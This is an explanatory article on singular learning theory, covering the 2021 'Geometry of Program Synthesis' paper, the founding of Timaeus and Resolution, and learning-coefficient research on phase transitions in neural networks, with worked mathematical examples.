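# James Wallbridge's work with Daniel Murfet and James Clift, and what Timaeus's research took from it

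## The Melbourne group, singular learning theory and the founding of Timaeus

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over about two decades with his students and collaborators. James Clift, Daniel Murfet and James Wallbridge came to it from work on logic. Their 2021 paper, *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, treats a computer program as a singular point of a loss function. Timaeus, a research organisation founded in 2023 with Murfet as its research director, uses the same theory to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training. This research is intended to contribute to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

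### Basic concepts

A statistical model has parameters, which in a neural network are the weights that training adjusts. Each setting of the parameters gives a rule for making predictions, and the loss measures how badly that rule fits the data. Here, the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters, and with each example shifts probability towards the parameters that made the example likely. The distribution after n examples is the posterior, which at a parameter w is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)), where φ is the prior and Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples. The geometry that matters in singular learning theory is that of the population loss, the average loss over all the data the source could produce.

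In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet explained to the podcast host Filan in 2024 that textbook statistics makes two assumptions about this set-up. Different parameters must give different models, and even an infinitesimal change of parameter must change the model. When both assumptions hold, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the best parameter as data accumulate. Neural networks violate both assumptions. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights leading into such a unit and halving the weights leading out does not change what the network computes. A model is singular if its parameters can vary in this way without changing the model.

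Murfet finds that scaling symmetry rather boring, since it follows from the network's design whatever the network has learned. He is more interested in how the amount of freedom differs from one solution to another, which the learning coefficient, λ, measures. In his example, a model has ten parameters. Near one solution the loss rises as a sum of ten squares, x₁² + … + x₁₀², so a step in any direction makes the fit worse, and λ = 5. Near another solution the loss is a sum of only eight squares, so two parameters can vary without changing the loss. The minimum there is a two-dimensional plane instead of a point, and λ = 4.

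The half in "half the number of squares" comes from volume. With ten squares, the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius √ε, and its volume shrinks like ε⁵ as ε goes to zero. With eight squares, they fill an eight-dimensional ball extended along the two free directions, and the volume shrinks like ε⁴. In general, λ is the exponent of this shrinkage, up to a logarithmic correction, so it is also defined for losses that are not sums of squares. For example, x² and x⁴ each have a single isolated minimum, but x⁴ is flatter there, so its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. A low λ means that a relatively large region of parameter space has a loss close to the minimum.

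Free directions can also cross. The function x²y² is zero along both axes. At the origin, one can move along either axis without increasing the loss, though not along both at once, while elsewhere on an axis only one direction is free. The crossing is a singularity, a point where the set of minima stops being a smooth curve or surface. λ is 1/2 at all of these points, and the crossing affects only the logarithmic correction. To find λ for a complicated loss, mathematicians change coordinates until the singularity breaks into simple pieces, a technique called resolution of singularities. This is hard work, and Murfet described the older literature to Filan as roughly one PhD student per model. In that literature and the 2021 paper, λ is called the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. The local learning coefficient is λ measured near one chosen parameter, such as the weights of a trained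 network.

The free energy of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the region's posterior weight, up to a constant, so low free energy means high probability. For large n it is approximately

n·L + λ log n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region. The second term follows from the volumes above. After n examples, parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n carry almost no weight. The parameters that remain occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n.

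The two terms can favour different solutions. Suppose that the ten-square solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the eight-square one. The first term then favours the ten-square solution by 0.01n, while the second favours the eight-square solution by log n, because the ten-square solution's λ is larger by one. The second difference is larger until n reaches about 650. Beyond that number, most of the posterior weight moves to the more accurate and more complex solution, a change called a Bayesian phase transition. λ also affects prediction error. A Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds its lowest possible value by about λ/n, so 2λ takes the place of the number of parameters in textbook statistics.

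Murfet himself raised two cautions about this. First, the formula holds for large n and leaves out smaller terms. One of these, a constant through which the prior enters, was large enough to matter at the sample sizes of his group's toy experiments. The second caution is more serious for real networks. Engineers train them by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a single set of weights batch by batch to reduce the loss and never computes a posterior. Murfet's group expects this process to resemble Bayesian learning in important ways, but that is a hypothesis for experiments to test, and he told Filan that nobody has rigorously justified the step from one to the other.

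### The papers before 2021

Murfet trained as an algebraic geometer, then worked for some years on linear logic, which keeps track of how often a proof uses each of its assumptions. He and Clift wrote *Derivatives of Turing Machines in Linear Logic* (2018). A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape and a table of instructions. Clift and Murfet encoded such machines as proofs in linear logic, differentiated the proofs, and showed that the derivatives measure rates of change of probabilities. They then applied the result to searching for a Turing machine by gradient descent. Programs are ordinarily discrete, but the paper gave a way to vary them continuously.

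*Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer* (2019), by Clift, Dmitry Doryn, Murfet and Wallbridge, modified the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2020. A Transformer uses attention to update its representation of each item, typically a word. Each item has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, and the dot product of item i's query with item j's key determines how much j's value contributes to i's updated representation. This relates items in pairs, like the edges of a graph. The new design adds a relation among three items, like a filled triangle, which topologists call a 2-simplex.

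For a query a and two keys b and c the strength of the three-way relation is

⟨a, b, c⟩ = ‖(a·b)c − (a·c)b + (b·c)a‖.

This number is zero when the three vectors are mutually perpendicular and reaches its maximum, the product of their lengths, when they are linearly dependent. The values of the two other items then combine through a tensor product, which contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other, and a learned map reduces the result to the usual size. Comparing all triples of N items would take on the order of N³ steps, so each item attends only to pairs drawn from about √N extra "virtual" items, which ordinary attention updates. There are about N such pairs, which reduces the number of steps to the order of N², the same as for a standard Transformer.

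Both the use of tensor products and the test came from linear logic. In the puzzle game BoxWorld, a player collects coloured keys that open boxes containing other keys, until one of them opens the box with a gem. Each key works only once, so "a blue key yields a red key" is not an ordinary implication, because using the blue key destroys it. Linear logic has a connective for this case, and a strategy that reaches the gem corresponds to a proof in linear logic that the gem is obtainable. Clift and colleagues built a harder variant in which the gem needs two keys, each at the end of its own path. Taking a "bridge" between the paths wastes a key and makes the puzzle unsolvable. They trained agents on this variant by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), and the agent with three-way attention did better than an otherwise similar agent with ordinary attention. The result covers one small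 game whose logical structure is close to the ideas behind the design, and Clift and colleagues concluded only that such designs deserve further study.

In 2025 Aurko Roy and colleagues, working outside the Melbourne group, studied 2-simplicial attention further in *Fast and Simplex*. They wrote an efficient implementation for language models and found that, for a fixed amount of training text, 2-simplicial attention outperformed standard attention on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks.

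The design of the 2019 block does not use singular learning theory. Murfet told Filan that he became interested in the theory separately. The success of the Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws, which describe how networks improve regularly with size and data, persuaded him that deep learning had real scientific content. Looking for a way in with the mathematics he knew, he opened Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, decided that it could not possibly be true, put it away and later came back to it. In 2020 he published *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* with the statistician Susan Wei and four others. The paper argued that neural networks are singular, that standard approximations assuming a bell-shaped posterior are therefore wrong for them, and that deep learning researchers ought to take up Watanabe's theory. Neither Clift nor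 Wallbridge is an author. The 2021 paper combined this line of work with the earlier one on logic and Turing machines.

### How alignment came in

None of these papers began as safety research. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later a doctoral student at University College London, prompted Murfet to consider alignment by seeking him out and asking what singular learning theory could contribute to it. Murfet told Filan that his first answer was "no, I don't think it is useful for alignment". The alignment papers that made sense to him as a mathematician, by researchers such as Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, seemed far from statistical learning. Singular learning theory was also still highly abstract, and he had been very pessimistic that anyone would ever estimate λ for a large network.

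He changed his mind as he read more about the alignment problem. Because he already believed that AI capabilities would keep improving with scale, the problem now seemed serious enough to try the question again. In mid-2023 he outlined an idea based on an analogy with developmental biology. If learning passes through phases, as the Bayesian theory predicts, those phases might show how structure develops in a network, as stages of growth do in an embryo. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students worked the idea out further, and it became the research programme called developmental interpretability.

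### Timaeus

Planning for Timaeus began in June 2023, around the time of a conference on singular learning theory and alignment in Berkeley. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) made the organisation public on 22 October 2023 and introduced a core team of four. Murfet, who was still at the University of Melbourne, directed research. Hoogland was executive director, van Wingerden ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. Hoogland and van Wingerden both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from Amsterdam. The organisation is named after the Platonic dialogue that matches the elements to the regular solids. The founders called that theory wrong but admired the faith in mathematics behind it.

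Timaeus started on a grant of $142,000 through the funding platform Manifund, said that it could use another $500,000, and hoped to raise between one and five million dollars in 2024 if the research went well. It also published what it considered the best objection to its programme, which was that phase transitions do occur in the training of neural networks, but nobody yet knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment work. In its first progress update, four months later, Timaeus listed among its main uncertainties whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at a useful scale, and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models.

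Neither Wallbridge nor Clift appears in the founding announcement, which names the core team, two research assistants, thirteen collaborators and two advisers. Several of the collaborators, including Susan Wei, were Murfet's colleagues and students at Melbourne. On this evidence, the 2021 paper is connected to Timaeus through Murfet and the paper's ideas.

Larger funders followed, including the foundation Open Philanthropy, which made two grants totalling $1,557,000 in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. A year later, Timaeus was still recruiting under its own name for remote posts with hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London, according to its *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles*.

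### Resolution

In June 2026 most of Timaeus's leadership moved to a much larger new nonprofit called Sequent. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and their colleague Marco Cozzi founded it with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and two members of that institute's Alignment Team. Two weeks later they found that a new formal-verification company already had the name, so they changed theirs to Resolution. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they chose the name because it refers both to a classic algorithm for generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, on which Watanabe's theory depends.

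Resolution plans to employ between 40 and 80 people within two years and to pursue many theoretical and experimental approaches to alignment at once, using AI heavily to automate the research. It said that the two founding groups were joining forces and that more researchers from Timaeus would follow, but left open whether Timaeus would continue as a separate body. Murfet had by then given up a tenured post in pure mathematics. Resolution places singular learning theory under learning theory, one of several research areas that also include game theory and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). The founders acknowledged that singular learning theory might identify the points in training at which to intervene, but not the behaviour to aim for, which would have to come from other work, such as scalable oversight.

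Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution in July 2026, according to the date given in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the base grant at $108 million, with a further $52 million that depends on hiring and the need for computing power. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving described the grant as its largest ever for AI safety. The sum is more than a thousand times what Timaeus started with, but it pays for a far broader programme. One later addition is a team for agent foundations, the theory of what minds and goals are. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen described a research tradition quite separate from Watanabe's and added that joining did not mean endorsing everything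 else Resolution does.

Resolution has continued to work on singular learning theory, and now uses AI agents for some of that work. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 478* in October that a Resolution researcher had used agents to formalise Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The researcher and the agents first drew up a 112-page plan, which the agents carried out in about a week, producing some 600,000 lines of Lean at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has already used the resulting library to extend parts of singular learning theory. It next wants a better theory of sampling from the posterior, as a step towards shaping how models learn.

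## The 2021 view: a program is a singularity of a loss function

In their 2021 paper, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge start from the synthesis problem, the task of finding a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. They place all programs of a given size in a continuous space, define a loss on that space, and study the shape of the loss around the programs that solve the problem.

### From a table of instructions to a loss

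A Turing machine reads one square of its tape at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states. Its program is a table with one row for each combination of symbol and state. Each row gives the symbol to write, the next state, and the direction to move (left, right or stay). A universal Turing machine can run any such table, which it reads from a separate description tape. To simulate one step, the machine in the 2021 paper scans the description tape row by row, comparing each row's symbol and state with the current ones. It copies the instructions from the matching row to a staging tape and carries them out after the scan. Each simulated step takes ten of the machine's own steps per row, plus five. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge call the machine pseudo-universal because it runs only programs that use one fixed alphabet and set of states.

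To make the space continuous, they replace each instruction in the table with a probability distribution over its possible values. The result is a noisy Turing machine, an idea that *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) traces to the 2021 paper. Ordinary programs are the corners of the space, where every distribution puts all its weight on one value. With N symbols and M states, each row has N − 1 free numbers for the symbol, M − 1 for the state and two for the direction, for a total of N + M. There are NM rows, so the space has NM(N + M) dimensions.

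Running a noisy machine w on an input x for a fixed number of steps gives a probability p(y|x,w) for each final state y. The rule for carrying the uncertainty forward comes from Clift and Murfet's earlier work on linear logic, and it differs from ordinary probability. In one of the paper's examples, a machine shifts a string of three letters to the left by the number on a counter. Suppose the counter is at 2 with probability h and at 0 otherwise. Under ordinary probability, the string moves two places or none. Under the paper's rule, the machine in effect draws a new value each time it reads the counter, so the string moves one place with probability 2h(1 − h). Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge accept this because tracking the full joint probabilities would take a lot of computation, and because the simpler rule agrees with the way linear logic differentiates programs. Murfet and Troiani (2025),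 in *Programs as Singularities*, later gave the rule a more physical interpretation, in which the universal machine reads its description tape through a noisy channel and can misread the same entry differently each time.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w), which measures how far the machine's output probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over the inputs:

K(w) = Σₓ q(x) Σᵧ q(y|x) log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x,w) ].

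Here q(x) is the probability of input x, and q(y|x) is the true probability of output y given x. K is zero exactly when the machine reproduces the true outputs on every input that can occur.

The shift machine shows what the zeros of K can look like. Let the first letter also be uncertain, an A with probability k, and let the other two letters be A and B. The first letter after the shift is then an A with probability f = (1 − h)²k + 2h(1 − h). If the true output is A half the time, K is zero wherever f = ½, which is a curve in the square of possible values of h and k. Close to the curve, K is approximately 2(f − ½)². This has one squared term, while a regular model with two parameters would have two, so λ is ½ instead of 1.

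Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge conclude that the solutions of a synthesis problem form an extended set with a complicated shape, rather than isolated low points of K, and that each program that solves the problem is a singular point of K. The last claim needs amending for problems where each input has one right answer. Suppose one entry of the table is wrong with probability h, and the error always spoils the output. The loss is then −log(1 − h), which rises from zero with slope 1. The program is therefore not a critical point (a point where the slope is zero), and it is the lowest point only because h cannot be negative. Murfet and Troiani fixed this by mixing a small chance of random error into both the true outputs and the model's, which makes the loss rise like h². Snikkers and colleagues confirm that without this step the solutions need not be critical points.

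The change also makes the loss finite for a machine that gives a wrong answer with probability 1, which has an infinite loss under the original definition. And it halves λ, because a loss that rises like h² is flatter near zero than one that rises like h.

### A worked case: does the string contain an A?

The paper's main example, detectA, is the problem of accepting strings of A's and B's that contain an A and rejecting all others. There are three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states (reject and accept), so the space has 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 dimensions, and a regular model would have λ = 15. Murfet and Troiani print two machines that solve the problem, the natural solution and one that the 2021 experiments found by sampling. Both begin in the reject state on the first letter.

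| Symbol read | Current state | Natural machine | Machine found by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | reject | write blank, reject, stay | write B, reject, right |
| blank | accept | write blank, accept, stay | write blank, accept, left |
| A | reject | write A, accept, stay | write blank, accept, left |
| A | accept | write A, accept, stay | write blank, accept, left |
| B | reject | write B, reject, right | write blank, reject, right |
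| B | accept | write B, accept, stay | write blank, accept, left |

The sampled machine erases letters as it goes and keeps moving left after accepting, but neither affects the answer. Any table with the same six next states, and the same two moves to the right in the reject state, solves the problem, whatever it writes and however else it moves. The six next states fix six of the 30 numbers and the two moves fix four, so the other 20 are free.

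The 2021 paper used a smaller, 14-dimensional family of solutions. Watanabe proved that λ is at most half the number of directions outside the family, which gives a bound of (30 − 14)/2 = 8. The twenty-dimensional family lowers the bound to 5. Both bounds assume that the loss rises with the square of the distance from the solutions. K, as the 2021 paper defined it, can rise linearly, in which case the same argument gives weaker bounds of 16 and 10.

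### Estimating λ by sampling

Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge could not calculate λ exactly, so they estimated it. They raised the likelihood in the posterior to a power β, the inverse temperature. As the temperature T = 1/β rises, the posterior spreads out and the average loss over it increases. Watanabe had shown that the average of nLₙ, the total loss on the n examples, increases by about λ for each unit of T.

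Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge drew samples at five temperatures with the No-U-Turn sampler, which uses gradients to take long paths through the parameter space and ends a path when it starts to turn back. They fitted a straight line to the five averages by generalised least squares, took its slope as the estimate, and averaged the slopes over several datasets. For detectA they used four datasets of 200 strings, and 20,000 samples for each dataset and temperature after discarding the first 1,000.

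The detectA estimates were highest when the strings had at most seven letters (about 8.1 and 6.5, for two choices of the central temperature) and lowest when they had at most ten (about 3.2 and 3.4). The standard deviations were large, between 1.0 and 3.5.

A second problem, parityCheck, is to accept strings with equal numbers of A's and B's. The known solution crosses off one A and one B at a time and rejects if any letter is left over. It has four symbols and six states, so there are 240 parameters and the regular value is 120. The estimates were 4.4, 4.0 and 3.9 for strings of up to five, six and seven letters, with standard deviations below 0.4. They came from three datasets of 100 strings and only 2,000 samples each.

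The authors wanted to show that rough estimates consistent with the theory could be obtained with little computation. They warned that they were not aiming for accuracy, which would have needed much longer runs. Consistency with the theory is a weak test here, because the theory gave only upper bounds and almost any low estimate would have passed. Still, the estimates suggest that these models are far from regular.

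It is less clear that the estimates measure the complexity of correct programs. A detectA machine should reject only strings without an A, and few random strings of four or more letters lack one. Under the paper's sampling scheme, such strings make up about 3% of inputs when the limit is seven letters and fewer than 2% when it is ten, or about six and four strings in a dataset of 200. A noisy machine that accepts nearly everything therefore has a low loss. The temperatures used also make the posterior only about as sharp as one from 30 examples at T = 1, so such machines may account for part of the estimate, and for its fall as the strings get longer. The same doubt applies to the very low figures for parityCheck, where a machine that always rejects is right on at least 80% of inputs. The sampler did reach at least one correct detectA machine, the one in the table.

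### Program length as a bound on λ

The paper's theorem connects λ to an older idea of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that does a job. A program that uses only N′ of the N available symbols and M′ of the M states needs M′N′ rows. Let c be the smallest value of M′N′ among programs that solve the problem. Then

λ ≤ ½(M + N)c.

The proof starts with a program that achieves the minimum. The machine never uses the rows for unused symbols and states when running this program, so those rows can hold any distributions without changing an answer. K is therefore zero on a family of noisy machines around the program, in which only c rows are fixed. Each row has M + N free numbers, so there are (M + N)c directions outside the family, and λ is at most half that number. The half again depends on the loss rising quadratically, so the proof works as written for the amended loss.

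The theorem improves on the bound for a regular model only when the shortest solution leaves some symbols or states unused. If a solution to detectA needs both states and all three symbols, then c = 6 and the bound is ½ × 5 × 6 = 15, the same as for a regular model. The better bounds of 8 and 5 come from freedom inside the rows, which a count of symbols and states doesn't measure. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge remarked more generally that λ is the finer measure because it also depends on how a program uses each symbol and state. They still called c the Kolmogorov complexity, which usually means the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For the task of printing a string from an empty input, with enough time allowed, c agrees with that length up to a constant factor.

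The theorem also runs in only one direction, since a short program guarantees a low λ but a low λ does not guarantee that a short program exists. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect λ to code length in a different way. They consider the Solomonoff distribution, which gives each program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ) and adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with the observed data. For any computable Bayesian model, they construct one program that imitates it. The program uses random bits to select smaller and smaller cells of the parameter space, and prints data drawn from the model at the centre of the current cell. The cells shrink fast enough that the probability the program gives to any dataset stays within a factor of about five of the Bayesian value, however large the dataset. It follows that n examples can be encoded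 in a length of at most about nL + λ log n, up to smaller terms, where L is the loss of the best parameter. Neither theorem makes λ a measure of program length, because the 2021 theorem only bounds λ by the length of a program and the 2026 theorem only bounds the length of a code by a formula containing λ.

### Programs as phases

Much of the paper's vocabulary comes from thermodynamics. The posterior has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each microscopic state of a physical system at a given temperature. Noisy machines correspond to the microscopic states, and the total loss to energy. In physics a phase, such as ice or liquid water, is a local minimum of the free energy. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge define a phase of a synthesis problem in the same way. Every program that solves the problem determines a phase, but a phase need not contain a solution.

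The posterior gives more weight to phases with lower free energy, nL + λ log n. In an invented example with two machines, the simple one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, and the accurate one has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 6. After 100 examples their free energies are about 19.2 and 32.6, so almost all the posterior weight is on the simple machine. The free energies are equal at n ≈ 497, and the odds shift fairly abruptly around that point, from about 7 to 1 for the simple machine at 450 examples to nearly 10 to 1 against it at 550.

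The paper calls this a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water, and predicts a series of them as examples accumulate. It replaces λ with its bound in terms of program length, which penalizes longer programs. The treatment is qualitative, and the experiments do not follow a transition as it happens. Murfet and Troiani later kept this account but added that the smaller terms in the free energy may matter a good deal for programs in particular.

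### Siren minima

An appendix applies this competition to a practical failure. Researchers who search for programs by gradient descent often find that the search settles somewhere and never reaches a solution. The authors suggest that it may have reached a "siren minimum", a region of wrong programs that is simple enough to have a lower free energy than any correct one. If the region's loss is K′ and its coefficient is λ′, the condition is

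nK′ + λ′ log n < λ log n,

where λ belongs to the synthesis problem itself. They offer this as a reasonable hypothesis, though it too assumes that gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning.

A siren minimum cannot have a loss above λ log n / n, because λ′ cannot be negative. With λ = 6, this upper bound is about 0.075 for 500 examples and 0.010 for 5,000. More data narrows the range of losses a siren minimum can have, and so does a smaller λ.

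Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge propose to lower λ by changing the programming language. Their universal machine follows its table one elementary instruction at a time. A designer could add special states that trigger a subroutine, so that one table entry replaces many. The same task would then have a shorter program and a different loss surface, perhaps with a lower λ and fewer places to get stuck. The paper's experiments do not test this.

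The paper's overall purpose was to improve program synthesis. Its abstract presents the geometric view as a source of new directions in that field, including the study of phase transitions, complexity and generalisation. Its discussion ends with the hope that the work will help develop a new generation of synthesis machines. The paper treats neural networks as one example of a system that finds programs by adjusting continuous parameters. Its stated aims do not include AI safety or alignment, and its reference list contains no work on either.

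## The 2023 view: networks develop in stages that the learning coefficient can detect

In July 2023 the future core team of Timaeus published a research agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), in which they proposed to understand a neural network by following how its internal structure forms. Mechanistic interpretability, the established approach, usually takes a finished network and looks for features, the parts that respond to something in the input, and circuits, the connections that combine them. The team wanted to watch for phase transitions during training, work out what each one added, and build up an account of the final network from these transitions.

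### Why transitions might matter for safety

One of their two main examples was the induction head, a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Catherine Olsson and others had shown in 2022 that induction heads form within a narrow window of training, during which the model also becomes much better at learning from its prompt. A dangerous ability could arrive just as abruptly, and the founders hoped that evaluators could use a detector of transitions to decide when to examine a network and which weights to look at. Ideally, developers could stop a network from forming misaligned values or a capability such as deceptiveness, or abort the training run.

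John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that this understated the case. Between transitions, a network changes slowly enough for an observer to extrapolate its behaviour. That extrapolation fails at a transition, so transitions are what safety researchers most need to detect.

In some formal systems in logic, a program can be identified with the record of the steps that built it. The founders also hoped, more ambitiously, that the history of transitions could serve as such a record for a neural network. They cited preliminary work in this direction by Clift and colleagues on a different kind of learning machine.

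The plan assumes that enough of a network's structure forms in transitions, and the founders listed four ways it could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with most structure forming gradually. They might happen almost constantly, so that nobody could pick out the important ones. Each might involve most of the network, or the structures they produce might be too isolated from one another to explain the whole network. The researchers therefore had to start by collecting examples of transitions, and for that they needed something to measure.

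### The learning coefficient of a single network

The 2021 paper's free-energy formula already gave each phase its own coefficient, λᵢ, but its experiments estimated one number for a whole synthesis problem, never the coefficient at a chosen point. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, first posted in August 2023 and later expanded) defined the coefficient at a single point and gave a practical way to estimate it.

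Let w\* be a local minimum of the population loss, and draw a small ball around it in which no parameter has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w\*. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ(w\*) · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, equal to 1 in the simplest cases. The exponent λ(w\*) is the local learning coefficient. For the loss w₁² + w₂² it is 1, and for w₁²w₂⁴ it is ¼. Lau and colleagues also give the number a meaning in terms of information. When m is 1, halving a small tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to say where in the ball the acceptable parameters are.

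Their estimator is

λ̂(w\*) = nβ · [ E(Lₙ(w)) − Lₙ(w\*) ], with β = 1/log n.

The last term, Lₙ(w\*), is the trained network's average loss on n examples. E(Lₙ(w)) is the average loss of nearby networks, drawn at random with a probability proportional to

exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖² ).

The first part of the exponent favours networks with a low loss, and the inverse temperature β controls how strongly. The second part pulls the samples back towards w\*, with a strength γ that the researcher chooses. The bracket in the estimator therefore measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights move away from w\*. Multiplying by n turns an average loss into a total, and multiplying by β corrects for the temperature.

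The formula gives the right answer for the earlier example of a loss with ten squares. Without the pull towards w\*, each square contributes 1/(2nβ) to the average rise in loss, so the total rise is 10/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 5, which is λ.

Clift and colleagues had sampled the whole posterior of a synthesis problem, while the new method samples near one trained network. They had used the No-U-Turn sampler, which needs gradients over the full dataset. Lau and colleagues used stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes a small training step on a batch of examples, then adds the pull towards w\* and random noise. Each sample takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step. The 2021 method found λ as the slope of a line, which required five temperatures, but the new method needs only one because the loss of the trained network supplies the other point on the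 line, at temperature zero. The 2021 models had 30 and 240 parameters, and the largest in the later paper had about 100 million.

Those largest models were deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix can, but its loss surface is singular. The estimates agreed well with the exact learning coefficients that the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had found for these networks. Lau and colleagues then turned to ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated λ and better accuracy on new images. Nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18, so only comparisons between its estimates are meaningful.

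### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, looked for transitions in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network takes six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them into two, and is trained to recover the original six. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each input corresponds to a column of the matrix W, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. The arrows tend to settle into regular polygons, and Chen and colleagues proved that several of these are critical points of the loss.

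The two that matter most here are the 6-gon and the 5-gon. The 6-gon uses all six arrows and has a loss of 0.04819. The network has 18 parameters, but rotating the whole figure doesn't change the loss, so 17 directions affect it and λ is half that, 8.5. The 5-gon doesn't use one input. The arrow and the bias for that input can vary freely, which removes three more directions and lowers λ to 7, but the loss is higher, at 0.06874. A Bayesian learner should therefore prefer the 5-gon when it has few examples and the 6-gon when it has many. The free energy formula predicts that this switch happens at about 600 examples.

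To test this, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, using ten datasets of each size, and classified each sample by the polygon it formed. Most of the posterior weight moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that the theory can describe a real transition at a finite sample size, which the mathematics alone does not guarantee. Below 400 examples the classification became unreliable, and Chen and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the agreement there.

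They then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. They started one set of runs near a 4-gon, a poor solution, so that the network would pass through several other solutions. They started a second set, of 400 runs, from samples of the posterior at 100 examples. The loss stayed level for long periods, at values that matched the polygons and their variants, and then dropped. The estimated λ rose with each drop, and Chen and colleagues called the two curves "opposing staircases".

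From this they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some number of examples. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for every kind of transition they saw in training except two, where it was inconclusive. The converse fails, because the move from 5-gon to 6-gon, the clearest transition in the posterior, never appeared in the training runs. It may be too improbable at each step of training. The estimator gave negative values at some of the most degenerate solutions, which is impossible for a true λ, but it still ranked the solutions correctly.

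### Stages in small transformers

The next study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used a very small language model, a transformer with two attention layers and about three million parameters, trained on ordinary text. It also used a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, trained on a regression task in which each prompt contains input-output pairs from a hidden linear rule and the model has to predict the next output.

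They estimated λ at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the resulting curve, and marked where it briefly levelled off. These plateaus divided each training run into five stages. After identifying the stages, they used separate measurements of the model's behaviour and its parts to look for what had changed within each one.

| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 0–900: predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the current token alone | Steps 0–1,000: predicts zero whatever the prompt, the best guess without context |
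| 2 | Steps 900–6,500: learns common sequences of three and four tokens and begins to use word order | Steps 1,000–40,000: learns to work out the rule from the prompt |
| 3 | Steps 6,500–8,500: forms heads that attend to the previous token; λ falls | Steps 40,000–126,000: gets worse on unusually large inputs; λ falls |
| 4 | Steps 8,500–17,000: forms induction heads and starts learning from its prompt | Steps 126,000–320,000: the same decline continues; λ falls |
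| 5 | After step 17,000: no significant change | After step 320,000: no significant change |

The third and fourth stages of the language model build one circuit. An induction head can find what followed an earlier occurrence of a token only if another head has already marked each position with the token before it. The heads that mark positions form in the third stage and the induction heads form in the fourth, with a plateau between the two stages. Heads that later form the circuit start to exchange information in stage 2, before any sign of the circuit appears in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

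Hoogland and colleagues found these boundaries without specifying in advance what to look for, and similar ones appeared when they repeated the training from different random starting points. In the regression model, standard measures of the loss surface's curvature did not show the boundaries clearly. However, a researcher with enough measurements can usually find one that changes during a given stretch of training, and the team found nothing significant in the fifth stage of either model. The definition of λ also requires a local minimum, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. The estimates were stable when the pull towards w\* was strong enough, but their stability does not establish what they measure away from a local minimum.

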